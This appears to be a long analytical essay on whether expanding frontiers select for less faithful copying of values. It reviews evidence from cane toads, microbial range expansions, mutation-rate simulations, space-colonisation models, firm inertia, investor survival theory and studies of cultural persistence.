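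An observer may not be able to tell from average behaviour whether any agent has learned. Brennan and colleagues show that selection among many lineages, each with its own fixed division between task and conduct, can produce exactly the same average behaviour as the counting rule. Suppose the lineages start out spread evenly over every possible division, and the task is rewarded in eight of the first ten generations. The average share of copies choosing the task is then 75%, the same as for a single lineage that began without a leaning and learned from those ten generations. An observer would have to follow individual lineages to see that none in the first population has changed its values, while every agent in the second has changed its behaviour.

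## What expanding populations show

Biologists can watch frontiers directly because species that people carry to new continents often spread for decades through land where they have never lived. If the frontier conjecture holds for living things, populations at the advancing edge should copy themselves less faithfully than those in long-settled land behind it. Most studies of range edges measure other traits, usually how far animals move, but they still show how selection acts at a frontier. One simulation has tested copying fidelity itself.

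### Spatial sorting

Suppose half the agents in a population are slow and half are fast, and all start at site 0 on a line. Each agent leaves exactly one copy, which settles one site further out if the agent is slow and two sites further out if it is fast. After ten generations, the slow agents have reached site 10 and the fast ones site 20. Because every agent leaves one copy, half of the population is still fast and the selection term in the Price equation is zero, but all the agents at site 20 are fast.

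*An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time* (Shine, Brown and Phillips, 2011) calls this process spatial sorting. In animals, the fastest individuals then breed with one another at the edge, since the slow ones are behind. One parent may have got there through speed and the other through endurance, and some of their offspring inherit both. The next generation at the edge therefore includes animals faster than either parent, even without new mutations. Shine and colleagues compare this to a rowing race in which crews are assigned at random and nearby boats occasionally swap rowers, so that the leading boats gradually collect more of the strong ones.

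In a model built to check that sorting works without ordinary natural selection, an animal's tendency to move had no effect on its number of offspring. After 500 generations in a stable range, there was no net selection on that tendency. After 100 generations of expansion, genes for moving had become common at the edge of the range.

Shine and colleagues prefer to treat sorting as separate from natural selection, because sorting doesn't require differences in reproduction. But if selection also includes gains in influence, sorting counts as selection whenever being at the edge brings influence, for example through a claim to empty land.

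Agents that copy themselves whole would go through only the first step. The fastest existing lineage would fill the edge, and the expansion would then stop speeding up until a copying error or a redesign produced a faster one. Agents that traded parts of their designs with their neighbours would be more like the rowers.

### Cane toads

The best-studied case is the cane toad, which people brought to Australia in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane. *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports that the toads' front was advancing about five times as fast as it had at first. The range grew by about 10 km a year from the 1940s to the 1960s and later by more than 50 km a year, according to passages from the paper quoted in Ahlstrom's *Toxic toads spread faster in Australia*. Radio-tracking showed that toads at the front travel long distances every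 night, sometimes more than a kilometre, according to the researchers' website, Cane Toads in Oz.

Phillips and colleagues waited for the front at a site 60 km east of Darwin and spent ten months measuring the toads that passed. Longer-legged toads moved faster and arrived first, and toads in newly colonised areas had longer legs than those in old populations. But the leg data are noisy. Graphs reproduced in *Welcome, toad overlords* (2006), a blog post about the paper, show that leg length accounted for 34% of the variation in how far toads moved over three days. Leg length was only weakly related to order of arrival (11% of the variation), and the age of a population accounted for 5% of the variation in leg length.

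The later paper *It is lonely at the front* reports that relative leg length fell as the toads crossed Australia and rose again only in the populations at the very front. Long legs help toads leap away from predators but may be less suited to steady travel. Toads raised in captivity showed patterns similar to those in their parents' wild populations, so the differences are probably at least partly inherited. The toads are good evidence that faster movement evolves at a frontier, but weaker evidence that longer legs are the reason.

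The traits that speed toads up also cause spinal injuries, and highly dispersive toads die at higher rates. Shine and colleagues take this as a hint that sorting outweighs ordinary selection at the front, but say the data are too limited to settle the question. *Spatial Sorting Drives Morphological Variation in the Invasive Bird, Acridotheris tristis*, a study of the common myna, also treats the relative importance of sorting and selection as unsettled, and calls for experiments that raise animals from different parts of the range under the same conditions.

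In a laboratory experiment with bean beetles, reported in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, researchers let some populations spread naturally and shuffled the beetles' positions in others to prevent sorting. After ten generations, the sorted populations had spread 8.9% further on average. The variance in speed among them was also 41 times that of the shuffled populations, and the two slowest populations were both sorted. Sorting therefore raises the average speed of expansion but doesn't guarantee that any particular expansion speeds up.

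Sorting could act on values if they affect who leaves. Shine and colleagues suggest that sorting may favour boldness and a willingness to take risks. Guesses about which attitudes a frontier favours may be wrong, though. The review *Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which round gobies and signal crayfish at the invasion front were no more aggressive than those behind it, and sometimes less.

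### Chance at the edge

A few pioneers often found each new settlement at a frontier, and later settlements descend from them. Whatever genes the pioneers happened to carry become common over a large area, whether or not those genes helped them. Biologists call this gene surfing because the genes ride the advancing wave of settlers.

*Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2007), by Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues, showed the effect in microbes that differed only in the colour of their fluorescence. The researchers mixed the microbes and let them grow outward from a drop on a plate. The centre stayed mixed, but the expanding edge broke up into broad sectors of a single colour. Neither colour gave an advantage. Only the few cells at the edge contributed to further growth, and in each stretch of the edge one colour eventually died out by chance.

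The same thing can happen to values. Suppose half of the agents in a settled region hold a value V that has no effect on how they multiply or travel. Ten agents chosen at random found a new settlement, ten chosen at random from that settlement found the next, and so on. The chance that two randomly picked agents differ over V falls from 50% at the start to about 0.3% after 50 settlements. On about half of such frontiers everybody would hold V, and on the rest nobody would. Someone who compared the edge with the homeland might conclude that the pioneers had taken too little care to pass on their values, but the random choice of founders could produce this difference even if every agent copied its values perfectly.

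Chance also lets harmful variants spread. The table below gives the probability that a variant carried by a single agent eventually takes over a clonal population of constant size, calculated with the standard formula.

| Effect of the variant on reproduction | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% disadvantage | 9.1% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 20% advantage | 34% | 33% |

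In a population of 1,000, selection almost always prevents a slightly harmful variant from taking over, but among ten pioneers that variant is nearly as likely to take over as one with no effect. A large advantage still greatly improves a variant's chances in both groups. So at the edge of an expanding population, selection can strongly favor traits that help agents reach the next site while having almost no effect on any others.

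Harmful variants that build up this way are known as expansion load. *On the accumulation of deleterious mutations during range expansions* (Stephan Peischl and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations in which these variants accumulated steadily at the edge and could remain in the newly colonised regions for thousands of generations. Haubrock and colleagues write that migrants from the core limit the damage by bringing back lost variants, although too many migrants can dilute adaptations to local conditions. They add that breeding between separately founded populations can also restore variation. For agents, the counterpart would be regular contact with the homeland, or with a stored copy of the founder's values.

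Expansion load also matters for copying fidelity. A modifier that cut copying errors from 2% to 1% gave its holders an advantage of about 1%, and selection among ten pioneers would barely act on an advantage that small. Careful copying could therefore decay at a frontier because selection is too weak to maintain it. The conjecture is that selection there actively favours less careful copying, which is a stronger claim.

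### Mutation rates in a simulated invasion

In *Evolving mutation rate advances the invasion speed of a sexual species*, Cobben, Mitesser and Kubisch (2017) let the mutation rate evolve during a simulated expansion. The world was a grid of patches, 250 long and 20 wide, with temperature increasing steadily from 0 at one end to 10 at the other. Each patch could support about 100 animals and had a 5% chance per generation of losing its whole population. An animal that left its patch had a 20% chance of dying on the way.

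The animals reproduced sexually and carried genes for three traits: the probability of leaving home, the temperature at which the animal survived best, and the mutation rate of all its genes, including the mutation-rate gene itself. A fourth gene had no effect and served as a comparison. One mutation in ten was fatal, and the others shifted a gene's value up or down at random.

An animal perfectly suited to its own column lost little by moving to the next one. Ten columns from its own, the mismatch in temperature would reduce its chance of survival to 73%, and 25 columns away to 14%, before any deaths from crowding. A lineage could cross the grid only if its preferred temperature kept changing.

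Cobben and colleagues confined the species to the first 50 columns for 10,000 generations so that its genes could settle. They then let it spread for another 5,000 generations, and repeated the simulation 200 times. The animals filled the grid within 1,000 to 1,500 generations. Average mutation rates and the tendency to leave home rose during the advance, then fell once the range stopped growing. By then the animals had as much variety in preferred temperature as survival allowed, so further mutations mostly produced poorly adapted animals.

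As the conjecture predicts, error rates in the simulation are high near the frontier and lower after it closes, but the cause is different. Accurate copying takes no time in this simulation, so careless animals don't reproduce any sooner. High mutation rates spread by hitchhiking on the helpful changes they produce.

Sexual reproduction should separate the helpful genes from the error-prone copying, and Romero-Mujalli and colleagues concluded that raised mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species. Cobben and colleagues think they can evolve when a species is expanding. A few founders bring both the helpful genes and the error-prone copying to a new patch, and since their neighbours carry the same combination, mating doesn't separate the two. Mutation rates rose when the species expanded across a grid with random variation added to the temperature gradient, but not when it occupied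 the whole grid from the start and the climate warmed just as irregularly.

Mutation rates also rose without expansion, in a species that already filled the grid, when the climate warmed steadily. New conditions can therefore favour higher mutation rates even when there is no empty land to colonise. The paper's experiments did not include the reverse case, empty land with unchanged conditions, so they do not show whether room to expand is enough by itself.

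The researchers also tried to rule out that selection at the edge was too weak to keep mutation rates down. The species spread more slowly when they fixed the mutation rate at a low level, which shows that mutations helped the expansion. This doesn't quite show why high mutation rates became common within the population, since the rate that evolves can differ from the rate that is best for a lineage. The rise in mutation rates under steady warming is better evidence on that point, because no population there was at an advancing edge. Mutation rates also evolved to be higher when the researchers fixed a stronger tendency to leave home. Animals that move further meet new temperatures sooner, so they benefit more from offspring with mutations.

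The result depends on how harmful mutations are. When 90% of mutations were fatal instead of 10%, mutation rates still rose, but they peaked about ten times lower, and the species failed to fill the grid in 5,000 generations. Mutations in the simulation harm only an animal's offspring. In real animals they can also cause tumours in the parent, as Cobben and colleagues acknowledge, which would make high rates less advantageous. They mention an experiment on sexual yeast that had the opposite result, though it had no spatial element.

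A bacterial experiment also gives reason for doubt. In *Accumulation of Deleterious Mutations During Bacterial Range Expansions* (2017), Lars Bosshard and his co-authors grew bacteria outward across agar plates for about 1,650 generations. Error-prone strains became less fit over time, while strains with lower mutation rates did not. Error-prone strains improved in a well-mixed environment, so the decline required both frequent errors and life at an expanding edge. The experiment didn't let mutation rates evolve, and conditions were much the same across each plate, so the bacteria had little new to adapt to. Copying errors seem to be mainly a burden when conditions at the frontier stay the same, but the simulation suggests that they become useful when each step outward requires a change.

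### The three claims at a living frontier

The conjecture's reasoning combined three claims, and expanding populations bear on each of them differently.

The first claim, that selection is stronger at a frontier, is wrong as a general rule. Selection on dispersal may well be stronger there, but the small number of founders weakens selection on most other traits. Haubrock and colleagues note that selection on such traits may work better in the crowded core, where populations are larger.

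The second claim, that time spent on vetting is a bigger disadvantage when growth is fast, does better. In the standard model of a spreading population, which goes back to R. A. Fisher and J. G. Skellam, the front advances at a speed of

2√(rD),

where r is the growth rate at low density and D measures how quickly individuals spread out. A lineage that halves its growth rate by vetting its copies advances at 71% of its former speed. By the time a hasty rival has covered 1,000 km, the careful lineage has covered about 710 and will find the next 290 already occupied.

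In the toy model of vetting, careful agents lost ground because they multiplied more slowly. The model left out spatial sorting, through which careful agents at an advancing edge can lose ground even if they eventually leave just as many descendants, because others have reached the empty land first. Shine and colleagues mention animals that reach the front partly because they invest less in processes such as immune defence. This is perhaps the nearest thing in biology to skipping the checks, but investing less in immune defence is not a copying error, and none of the studies of toads, beetles or birds shows that animals at the front copy their genes less carefully in order to travel faster.

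The third claim was that novelty makes vetting less effective. Toads don't vet their offspring, so studying them can't test this claim. The biology does show, however, that novelty changes which kind of evolution predominates. According to Haubrock and colleagues, sorting and chance tend to dominate when a species spreads through conditions it already tolerates, and adaptation to local conditions becomes more important as it nears the limits of its tolerance. Only the second situation resembles the essay's qualitatively new frontier.

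What happens after a frontier closes also depends on the trait. *After the games are over* models why fast movement fades in places that the front has passed. While the population is still growing exponentially, it fades because slower individuals arrive later. Over longer periods, fast individuals decline if moving fast puts them at a disadvantage in crowded conditions. If it doesn't, they may persist and even spread from recently invaded areas. Values that a frontier favoured could likewise outlast it, unless they put their holders at a disadvantage once the area is crowded.

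### Colonists who value speed

The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to space travel in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists travel between resource-rich "oases" and use what they find there to launch further "seeds". They choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch and how fast to send them. Nobody can travel faster than light, so colonists who fall behind can't easily catch up. Far from the starting point, the colonists at the front will descend from those who did whatever it took to stay there. Hanson expects them to value mainly staying at the front, if nobody has property rights in unclaimed oases.

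A hypothetical example shows how little delay this allows. Suppose oases are 10 light years apart, ships travel at half the speed of light, and colonists spend five years at each oasis building new ships. Each step then takes 25 years. Colonists who spend another five years checking that their successors share their values take 30 years per step, so after 150 years they are one oasis behind. If oases are 1,000 light years apart, the steps take 2,005 and 2,010 years respectively, and the careful colonists fall one oasis behind only after about 800,000 years. They could avoid even this delay by checking during the 2,000-year flight.

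The grabby values thesis, which generalises Hanson's argument, is that some values dispose agents to claim territory more than others do. Other things being equal, those values will be more common among the agents who end up with the most territory. For example, colonists who just want to spread have an advantage over colonists who dislike polluting space. On this view, there should be much more selection within civilisations than between them, unless one set of values becomes permanently fixed early on.

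One reply is that agents may follow the patient agent's plan from the frontier essay. For example, agents who want many happy lives may at first race for territory almost as hard as agents who want only territory.

Another objection is that selection for grabby values needs many diverse agents competing for a long time, with the winners multiplying or gaining influence, and that a few organisations competing over a few years would provide little of this. A defender of the thesis replied that a real race for territory hasn't started. Once it does, the defender argued, agents who want to expand only if it is safe would either lose to those who don't care about safety, or join them and gradually lose influence because they slow things down.

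Biology suggests that the time needed may be shorter than the objection implies, at least in generations. The beetles diverged measurably in ten generations, and the toads' front sped up fivefold in about 70 years. The need for diversity is harder to meet. Shine and colleagues note that sorting fails if individuals don't differ in heritable ways that affect how they spread, and a million copies of one design might not. The beetle results also suggest caution about any single expansion. The sorted populations were faster on average, but a species that expands into space only once could turn out like the two slow ones.

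### Spreading is different from drifting

Neither Hanson's argument nor the grabby values thesis implies that selection favours value drift. A lineage that cares only about reaching the next oasis can keep that value unchanged for a million years. Selection at the edge depends on inheritance. If the offspring of fast toads were no faster than average, sorting could not have sped up the toads' front, because each generation would have started again at the average speed.

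Suppose every colony that values speed launches two ships, and each ship keeps that value with probability F. If F is below 0.5, the lineage will eventually die out. With ten ships per colony, it can survive as long as F is above 0.1. So a lineage on a rich frontier can survive with poor copying, but it still does better with good copying if that takes no extra time.

Different values could evolve differently at the same frontier. Selection would favour accurate copying of a desire to expand, but a sense of fairness that had no effect on travel would drift at random. If checking for fairness delayed departure, selection would favour colonists who skipped that check but kept any quick check for the desire to expand. The essay considers how near a frontier is, as though one level of value stability would suit everything an agent cares about. The answer may differ for each value, unless agents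 copy all their values together.

### The American frontier

Humans are the only species whose values researchers have studied at a real frontier. In 1893, the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that life on the edge of settlement had made Americans individualistic. Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse tested this in *Frontier Culture* (2020). They calculated how long each county had spent on the frontier between 1790 and 1890, counting a county as frontier while it was thinly populated and close to the line of settlement. They gauged past individualism by how often parents gave their children uncommon names.

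Frontier counties were more individualistic at the time. Long after the frontier closed, counties that had spent longer on it remained more individualistic and more opposed to redistributing income. The original difference could have arisen because individualistic people were more likely to move west (selective migration, which closely resembles spatial sorting) or because living there made people more individualistic (value drift).

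Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of people in the settled east are individualists, compared with 40% of migrants before they go west and 50% of the same migrants after ten years on the frontier. If everyone survives and stays, migration accounts for ten points of the 20-point gap between settlers and easterners, and frontier life accounts for the other ten. Someone who compared only the settlers with the easterners couldn't separate the two effects. Biologists handle the same problem by raising toads from different populations in the same conditions. For families, a researcher can compare the names parents chose for their children before moving with those they chose afterwards.

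Bazzi and colleagues found evidence of both selective migration and an effect of frontier exposure. The second finding gives some support to the idea that values change more near a frontier, but the shift was in one direction, whereas random copying errors would have pushed people both ways. The settlers may also have endorsed the change, if self-reliance worked well where they had few neighbours.

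The study doesn't measure whether frontier parents passed on their values less reliably than parents in the east. Names are also an indirect measure of individualism, since a couple with few neighbours may not know which names are common. An individualist might mind less if a child turned out differently, which would make frontier families somewhat like the easygoing lineage that accepts any successor. If so, that attitude lasted, because individualism was still more common in the former frontier counties generations after the empty land ran out.

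## What firms, markets and human cultures show

Records of firms, fortunes and customs go back centuries, much further than anyone has tracked an invading species. Firms persist by repeating their routines, fortunes persist when their owners don't spend them, and people pick up customs from parents, neighbours and rivals. None of these copies itself the way a bacterium does, but some firms, investors and customs gain influence at the expense of others, which is enough for selection in the sense used here.

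### Why firms resist change

In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection makes organisations hard to change, a property they called structural inertia. Customers, lenders and employees prefer organisations that behave consistently and can account for their decisions. Organisations achieve this by reproducing their structure every day through rules and routines, which also make reform harder. Reliable organisations survive more often, so the survivors tend to be rigid, even if rigidity itself doesn't help them.

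They expected changes to an organisation's core to be the most dangerous. The core consists of its stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and the kind of customer it seeks. An organisation that changes its core has to learn new routines and build new relationships, which takes resources away from its ordinary work. It may fail during the transition even if the change was a good one. Stated goals are the part of the core closest to values, although the results of a firm's choices can differ a good deal from the goals it announces.

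Suppose a reorganisation carries a one-off 10% risk of failure but then lowers the yearly risk from 5% to 4%. It improves the chance of survival only if the new conditions last more than about ten years, so an organisation whose surroundings change every five years would do better to stay as it is. Under the 1/T rule, by contrast, more frequent changes in the environment favoured more copying errors. A lineage of bacteria can try a change on a few spare copies, but a firm that changes its goals puts the whole firm at risk.

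Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, prove a version of the argument for a closed population, which no new organisations enter. Median inertia in the population rises over time. Suppose half of the organisations are rigid and fail at a rate of 5% a year, while the other half keep reorganising and fail at 8%. After 20 years, rigid organisations make up about 66% of the survivors, although none of them has become more rigid.

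The histories of 1,011 Finnish newspaper organisations over 193 years partly support the theory. When a newspaper changed, its risk of failure rose at once and then declined. A change also immediately made further changes of the same type more likely, and that effect faded too. If values behave like this, drift would come in bursts separated by long quiet periods. But the timing doesn't prove that the changes caused the failures, because a newspaper that is already losing readers is more likely to try something new. Several other studies found no rise in failures after organisations changed, and tests of whether core changes are more dangerous than peripheral ones have had mixed results.

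Part of the theory contradicts the frontier conjecture. According to *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, selection for inertia is stronger when organisations can foresee less of what a change will do. A change in one department can force changes in others, and an organisation that doesn't foresee them will start reforms that take far longer than planned. Foresight is poor at a qualitatively new frontier, so selection there should favour organisations that resist change. Similarly, in the vetting model, fidelity could rise in unfamiliar conditions if unvetted copies went wrong more often.

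### Breaks in technology

Rigid firms sometimes lose to newcomers. In a 1986 study of technological breakthroughs in the cement, airline and minicomputer industries, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson found that existing firms tended to introduce the breakthroughs that built on what they already knew how to do. New firms introduced most of the breakthroughs that made that knowledge worthless. Breakthroughs made an industry's environment richer and less predictable, so they resemble the frontiers in the 2022 essay.

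These findings are compatible with the theorem about inertia, which covers only closed populations. Existing firms can become more rigid on average while new firms with different goals and skills take over the industry. Individual firms would then look stable even while the industry as a whole changed rapidly.

Whether such an industry supports the frontier conjecture depends on where the founders of its new firms came from. If they used to work for the existing firms and took only some of the old routines with them, the new firms are altered successors, like the colonies that broke with their parent countries. The lineages that prospered would then be those with lower fidelity. If the founders came from elsewhere, one stable lineage has replaced another. Records of the founders' careers could distinguish the two cases, which a count of entries and failures can't do.

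### Luck and imitation

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition can make firms look well run even if nobody in them knows what works. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who looked later would find only the travellers on that road still driving, and might credit them with careful planning. In the same way, the firms that remain in a market are those that happened to make a profit, whatever they were trying to do.

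Alchian saw imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, but firms can imitate rivals as well as their own past. Suppose 10 of 100 firms use a profitable practice, no firm ever fails, and each year a tenth of the firms without the practice copy it. After ten years, 69 firms use it. If each firm counts as the only descendant of its earlier self, the selection term in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole increase. The practice spreads because other firms adopt it, whereas a helpful trait in biology usually spreads because its holders multiply.

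Imitation can therefore weaken selection on values. A family firm that wants to keep its town employed can copy a rival's accounting system without changing that goal, and the rival's advantage disappears before it has driven anyone out of business. But if the profitable practice is to close the plant and move abroad, the firm has to accept lower profits or change its goal.

### Which investors keep their wealth

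Markets can shift wealth between people without anyone being born or dying. Economists have asked whether this gradually moves wealth to those who understand the world best. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, give conditions under which it does and identify other qualities that can matter as much.

Their main result assumes complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible future event, such as a contract that pays only if next year's harvest fails. Each consumer has a discount factor β, which is the weight given to the next period relative to this one, and beliefs about which events are likely. In an efficient allocation no two consumers can both gain from a further trade. For consumers i and j this requires, after t periods,

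u′ᵢ(cᵢ)/u′ⱼ(cⱼ) = K · (βⱼ/βᵢ)^t · Pⱼ/Pᵢ.

Here c is a consumer's consumption, u′(c) is the value the consumer gets from a little more of it, P is the probability the consumer had assigned to the events that actually happened, and K is a constant that reflects starting wealth.

If j is more patient than i and equally accurate, the right side grows without limit. If the economy's total resources are bounded, j's consumption is bounded too, so extra consumption always has some value to j and the denominator on the left can't fall to zero. The numerator must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if i's consumption shrinks towards zero. The argument works for any utility functions with the usual shape, so risk aversion doesn't affect who survives, but it does affect how quickly the loser disappears.

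Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. When the odds stay the same from period to period, the investor with the highest ln β − D survives, where β is the investor's discount factor and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the investor's beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One investor knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, while another thinks the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.98. The accurate investor scores −0.051 and the mistaken one −0.040, so the mistaken investor eventually owns almost everything. If both have logarithmic utility, the accurate investor's wealth relative to the other's falls by two-thirds over 100 periods in the median case, though luck can hide the trend for a long time.

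Blume and Easley also find that, among investors who learn, the market selects, all else equal, for those who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and whose hypotheses include the truth. Among these, it selects for those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, since they reach the right answer sooner. A narrow set of hypotheses therefore helps in familiar conditions, but it may exclude the truth when conditions are qualitatively new. An investor who can never consider the right hypothesis will fall further and further behind those who can.

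This is close to decoupling, as described in the essay on frontiers. Someone who wants to spend money on yachts and someone who wants to spend it on peaceful forests do equally well if they are equally patient and well informed. Competition affects how soon people spend and what they believe, but not what they spend on.

Blume and Easley show that this result can fail when markets are incomplete, and that utility functions can then matter for survival. For example, an investor with an exaggerated fear of poverty may save so much that wrong beliefs become an advantage. In a later chapter, they show that even in complete markets, the published conditions were necessary but not sufficient for long-run survival.

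### How growth changes the winner

The argument above relied on total resources being bounded. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies a model in which the economy can grow. In this model, an investor survives only with the lowest "survival index", which depends on patience, accuracy of beliefs and relative risk aversion.

Relative risk aversion, γ, measures how steeply the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At γ = 1, doubling an investor's consumption halves the value of a little more, and at γ = 3 it cuts that value to an eighth. If total consumption grows at a long-run rate g, the efficiency condition gives the index

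I = ρ + γg + D,

where ρ is impatience, equal to −ln β. The new term is γg. It is zero when the economy doesn't grow, which returns the earlier result.

Suppose two investors are equally patient, have correct beliefs and start with equal consumption, but one has γ = 1 and the other γ = 3. The table shows how they divide total consumption after a century of steady, risk-free growth or decline.

| Change in total consumption | Share at γ = 1 | Share at γ = 3 |
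|---|---|---|
| Grows 7.2-fold (2% a year) | 84% | 16% |
| No change | 50% | 50% |
| Shrinks 7.2-fold | 6% | 94% |

The investor with γ = 3 dislikes uneven consumption. In a growing economy, this investor borrows against future income to spend more now, so the other investor accumulates more wealth. In a shrinking economy, the investor with γ = 3 saves for later, when there will be less to consume. In the first row, both investors grow richer, and the one with γ = 3 ends up consuming 2.3 times as much as at the start, despite losing most of an initially equal share.

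Curvature depends on what an agent values as well as on its temperament. An agent that wants one particular forest preserved gains little from more wealth once the forest is safe, so its γ is high, while an agent that wants as many forests as possible may have a γ near zero. Long growth shifts influence towards values that are hard to satisfy, and long decline shifts it towards values that modest wealth can satisfy. This resembles the grabby values thesis, but it doesn't require a race for territory or a lack of property rights. If growth then stops, the two investors' shares stay where they are, because γ no longer affects them.

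So growth changes which preferences selection favours, as nearness to a frontier does under the frontier conjecture. But the conjecture is about fidelity, and every investor in these models keeps the same preferences forever. The result supports only the more general idea that agents near a frontier face different selection from agents far from one.

Growth can also weaken selection for accurate beliefs. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that markets eliminate poor forecasters if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, and that the result can't be extended much further. In an economy that grows without limit, the result therefore applies only if investors' relative risk aversion is bounded.

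Wealth also differs from offspring because somebody has to inherit it. Suppose a patient family's fortune grows 1% a year faster than everyone else's, or by a factor of about 1.35 over a 30-year generation, but each heir may be impatient and spend it all. Patient families' total wealth then grows faster than other wealth only if heirs stay patient at least 74% of the time. Trusts that let heirs spend only the income are one way to preserve a fortune from impatient heirs.

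### When imitation brings no benefit

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a thought experiment to show that selection can produce ways of transmitting culture that leave a population no better off than one without imitators. This can happen even though people can copy their neighbours' customs much more easily than they can work out which customs suit the conditions.

Giuliano and Nunn's *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021) gives a simple model. Each person chooses between two actions. The one that suits current conditions gains them b, and the other loses them b. Traditionalists copy a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Everyone else gives up c, which is less than b, to learn which action is right. In each generation, a shock redraws the conditions with probability d, and each action is then equally likely to be right. People inherit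 their type from their parents, and those who gain more have more children.

While traditionalists are rare, they mostly copy people who have checked the conditions, so they get nearly the same benefit without paying for it. As they multiply, they increasingly copy one another, and more of their habits are out of date. They stop gaining on the rest when both types do equally well, which happens when the traditionalists' share is

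x = (c − db)/(c(1 − d)),

provided that d is less than c/b. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, traditionalists make up 89% of the population if conditions change with probability 0.1 per generation, 57% if the probability is 0.3, and none if it is 0.5 or more.

The average payoff is 0.5 in all three cases. People who learn for themselves always get b − c, and traditionalists multiply until they get the same, so the population is as well off as if nobody imitated anyone. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) extends the model to people who can learn from an AI system. The system reflects the population's average understanding one step earlier, so it lags in the same way.

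Imitation does help if people check what they copy. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, propose a learner who copies first and works things out alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. If everyone in the example with d = 0.1 learns this way and can detect a bad habit without losing any payoff, a copied action is wrong only 5% of the time, so the average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.975. Here the person who inherits a custom vets it, instead of the person who passes it on. A lineage of agents might likewise gain from successors that test the values they inherit, although those successors may also reject them.

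The model also predicts how fast customs change. If everyone follows the old custom when conditions shift, the share that has switched after n generations is 1 − x^n, where x is the proportion of traditionalists. More than half the population has switched after six generations if traditionalists make up 89% of it, and after two if they make up 57%.

### Unstable climates and tradition

Giuliano and Nunn tested both predictions with reconstructed temperatures for the years 500 to 1900. They divided the period into seventy 20-year generations and measured climatic instability as the standard deviation of the generations' average temperatures. To estimate how much instability the ancestors of each country's present population had lived through, they worked out where some 1,300 ethnic groups lived before industrialisation and where people speak the corresponding languages today.

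The researchers measured attitudes using the World Values Survey, an international poll. It describes someone who thinks it is important to follow the customs handed down by religion or family, and asks respondents how similar they are to that person on a scale from 1 to 6. Countries with more ancestral instability scored lower. After the researchers adjusted for distance from the equator, present income and two measures of historical development, a country one standard deviation higher in instability scored about 0.20 points lower, which is 0.36 of the standard deviation between countries.

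The researchers also compared people from different ethnic groups within the same country, which removes the effect of anything the whole country shares, such as laws and schools. The gap was then about 0.08 points, or 0.05 of a standard deviation. Part of the fall from 0.36 to 0.05 standard deviations is because individuals vary far more than national averages do. But the gap in points also shrank by more than half, so national differences other than ancestral climate may explain much of the larger figure.

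Customs persisted less in countries with unstable ancestral climates. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, a difference of ten percentage points in women's employment in 1970 was associated with a difference of 6.6 points in 2012. In the country with the least stable one, women's employment in 1970 barely predicted women's employment in 2012. Giuliano and Nunn also cite research on German towns over 600 years, which found that hostility to Jews persisted less in towns that were economically dynamic or open to trade. Such towns are more like a frontier than a changing climate is, and the finding shows that it can be welcome when attitudes are passed on less faithfully.

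Several things could produce these patterns without selection. Places far from the equator had more variable climates and also tend to be richer, so an imperfect adjustment for wealth could leave a false link between climate and tradition. Neighbouring countries share both weather and history, so the 75 countries amount to fewer than 75 independent tests. The early temperatures come from tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence, although measures that began as late as 1700 gave broadly similar results. Adding controls for education, trust, rugged terrain and ethnic diversity changed the results little.

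Migrants offer a better test because they no longer live in their ancestors' climate. Among the children of immigrants to the United States, those whose ancestors came from unstable climates were less likely to marry within their ancestral group or to speak its language at home. Native Americans whose ancestral lands had unstable climates were also less likely to speak an indigenous language.

### The dispute over the migrant data

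Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) challenged these results in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, a replication that borrows the original's title. They compared the description of each test on individuals with the code behind it and found 26 coding mistakes. For example, the test of indigenous languages counted all children under five as not speaking one, although the census hadn't asked about their language. After every correction the available data allowed, 9 of the 17 main estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The replication covered only part of the evidence and didn't re-estimate the comparison between countries.

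Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, reply that their published tables are correct and that most of the supposed mistakes are reasonable choices. The largest disagreement is over people outside identified metropolitan areas. Bertoli and colleagues drop them because the data don't show where they live, so they can't be compared with their neighbours. Giuliano and Nunn object that this removes rural America. They accept that their main estimates for Native Americans weaken significantly without these people, but note that the sample for the broadest estimate also shrinks by 65%.

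The most relevant test for value stability is whether parents' customs predict their children's less well in groups whose ancestors lived in unstable climates. Among the descendants of immigrants, they do, and the effect was larger after the corrections. In the corrected estimates, having a father who speaks a foreign language at home raises a child's chance of doing so by about 58 percentage points at an instability of 0.2, and by about 47 points at 0.3. Among Native Americans, the result depends on whether the sample includes people outside metropolitan areas. Without them, it holds for fathers but not for mothers, and it is based on fewer than 20 ethnic groups.

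The evidence therefore gives moderate support to the prediction that unstable conditions reduce cultural fidelity, though the size of the effect is less certain. However, a language isn't a value, and parents may have good reasons to raise children in English that are unrelated to how much they respect tradition. The prediction also concerns how much conditions change between generations, not room to expand, so in this model a people on a rich but stable frontier would have no reason to value tradition less.

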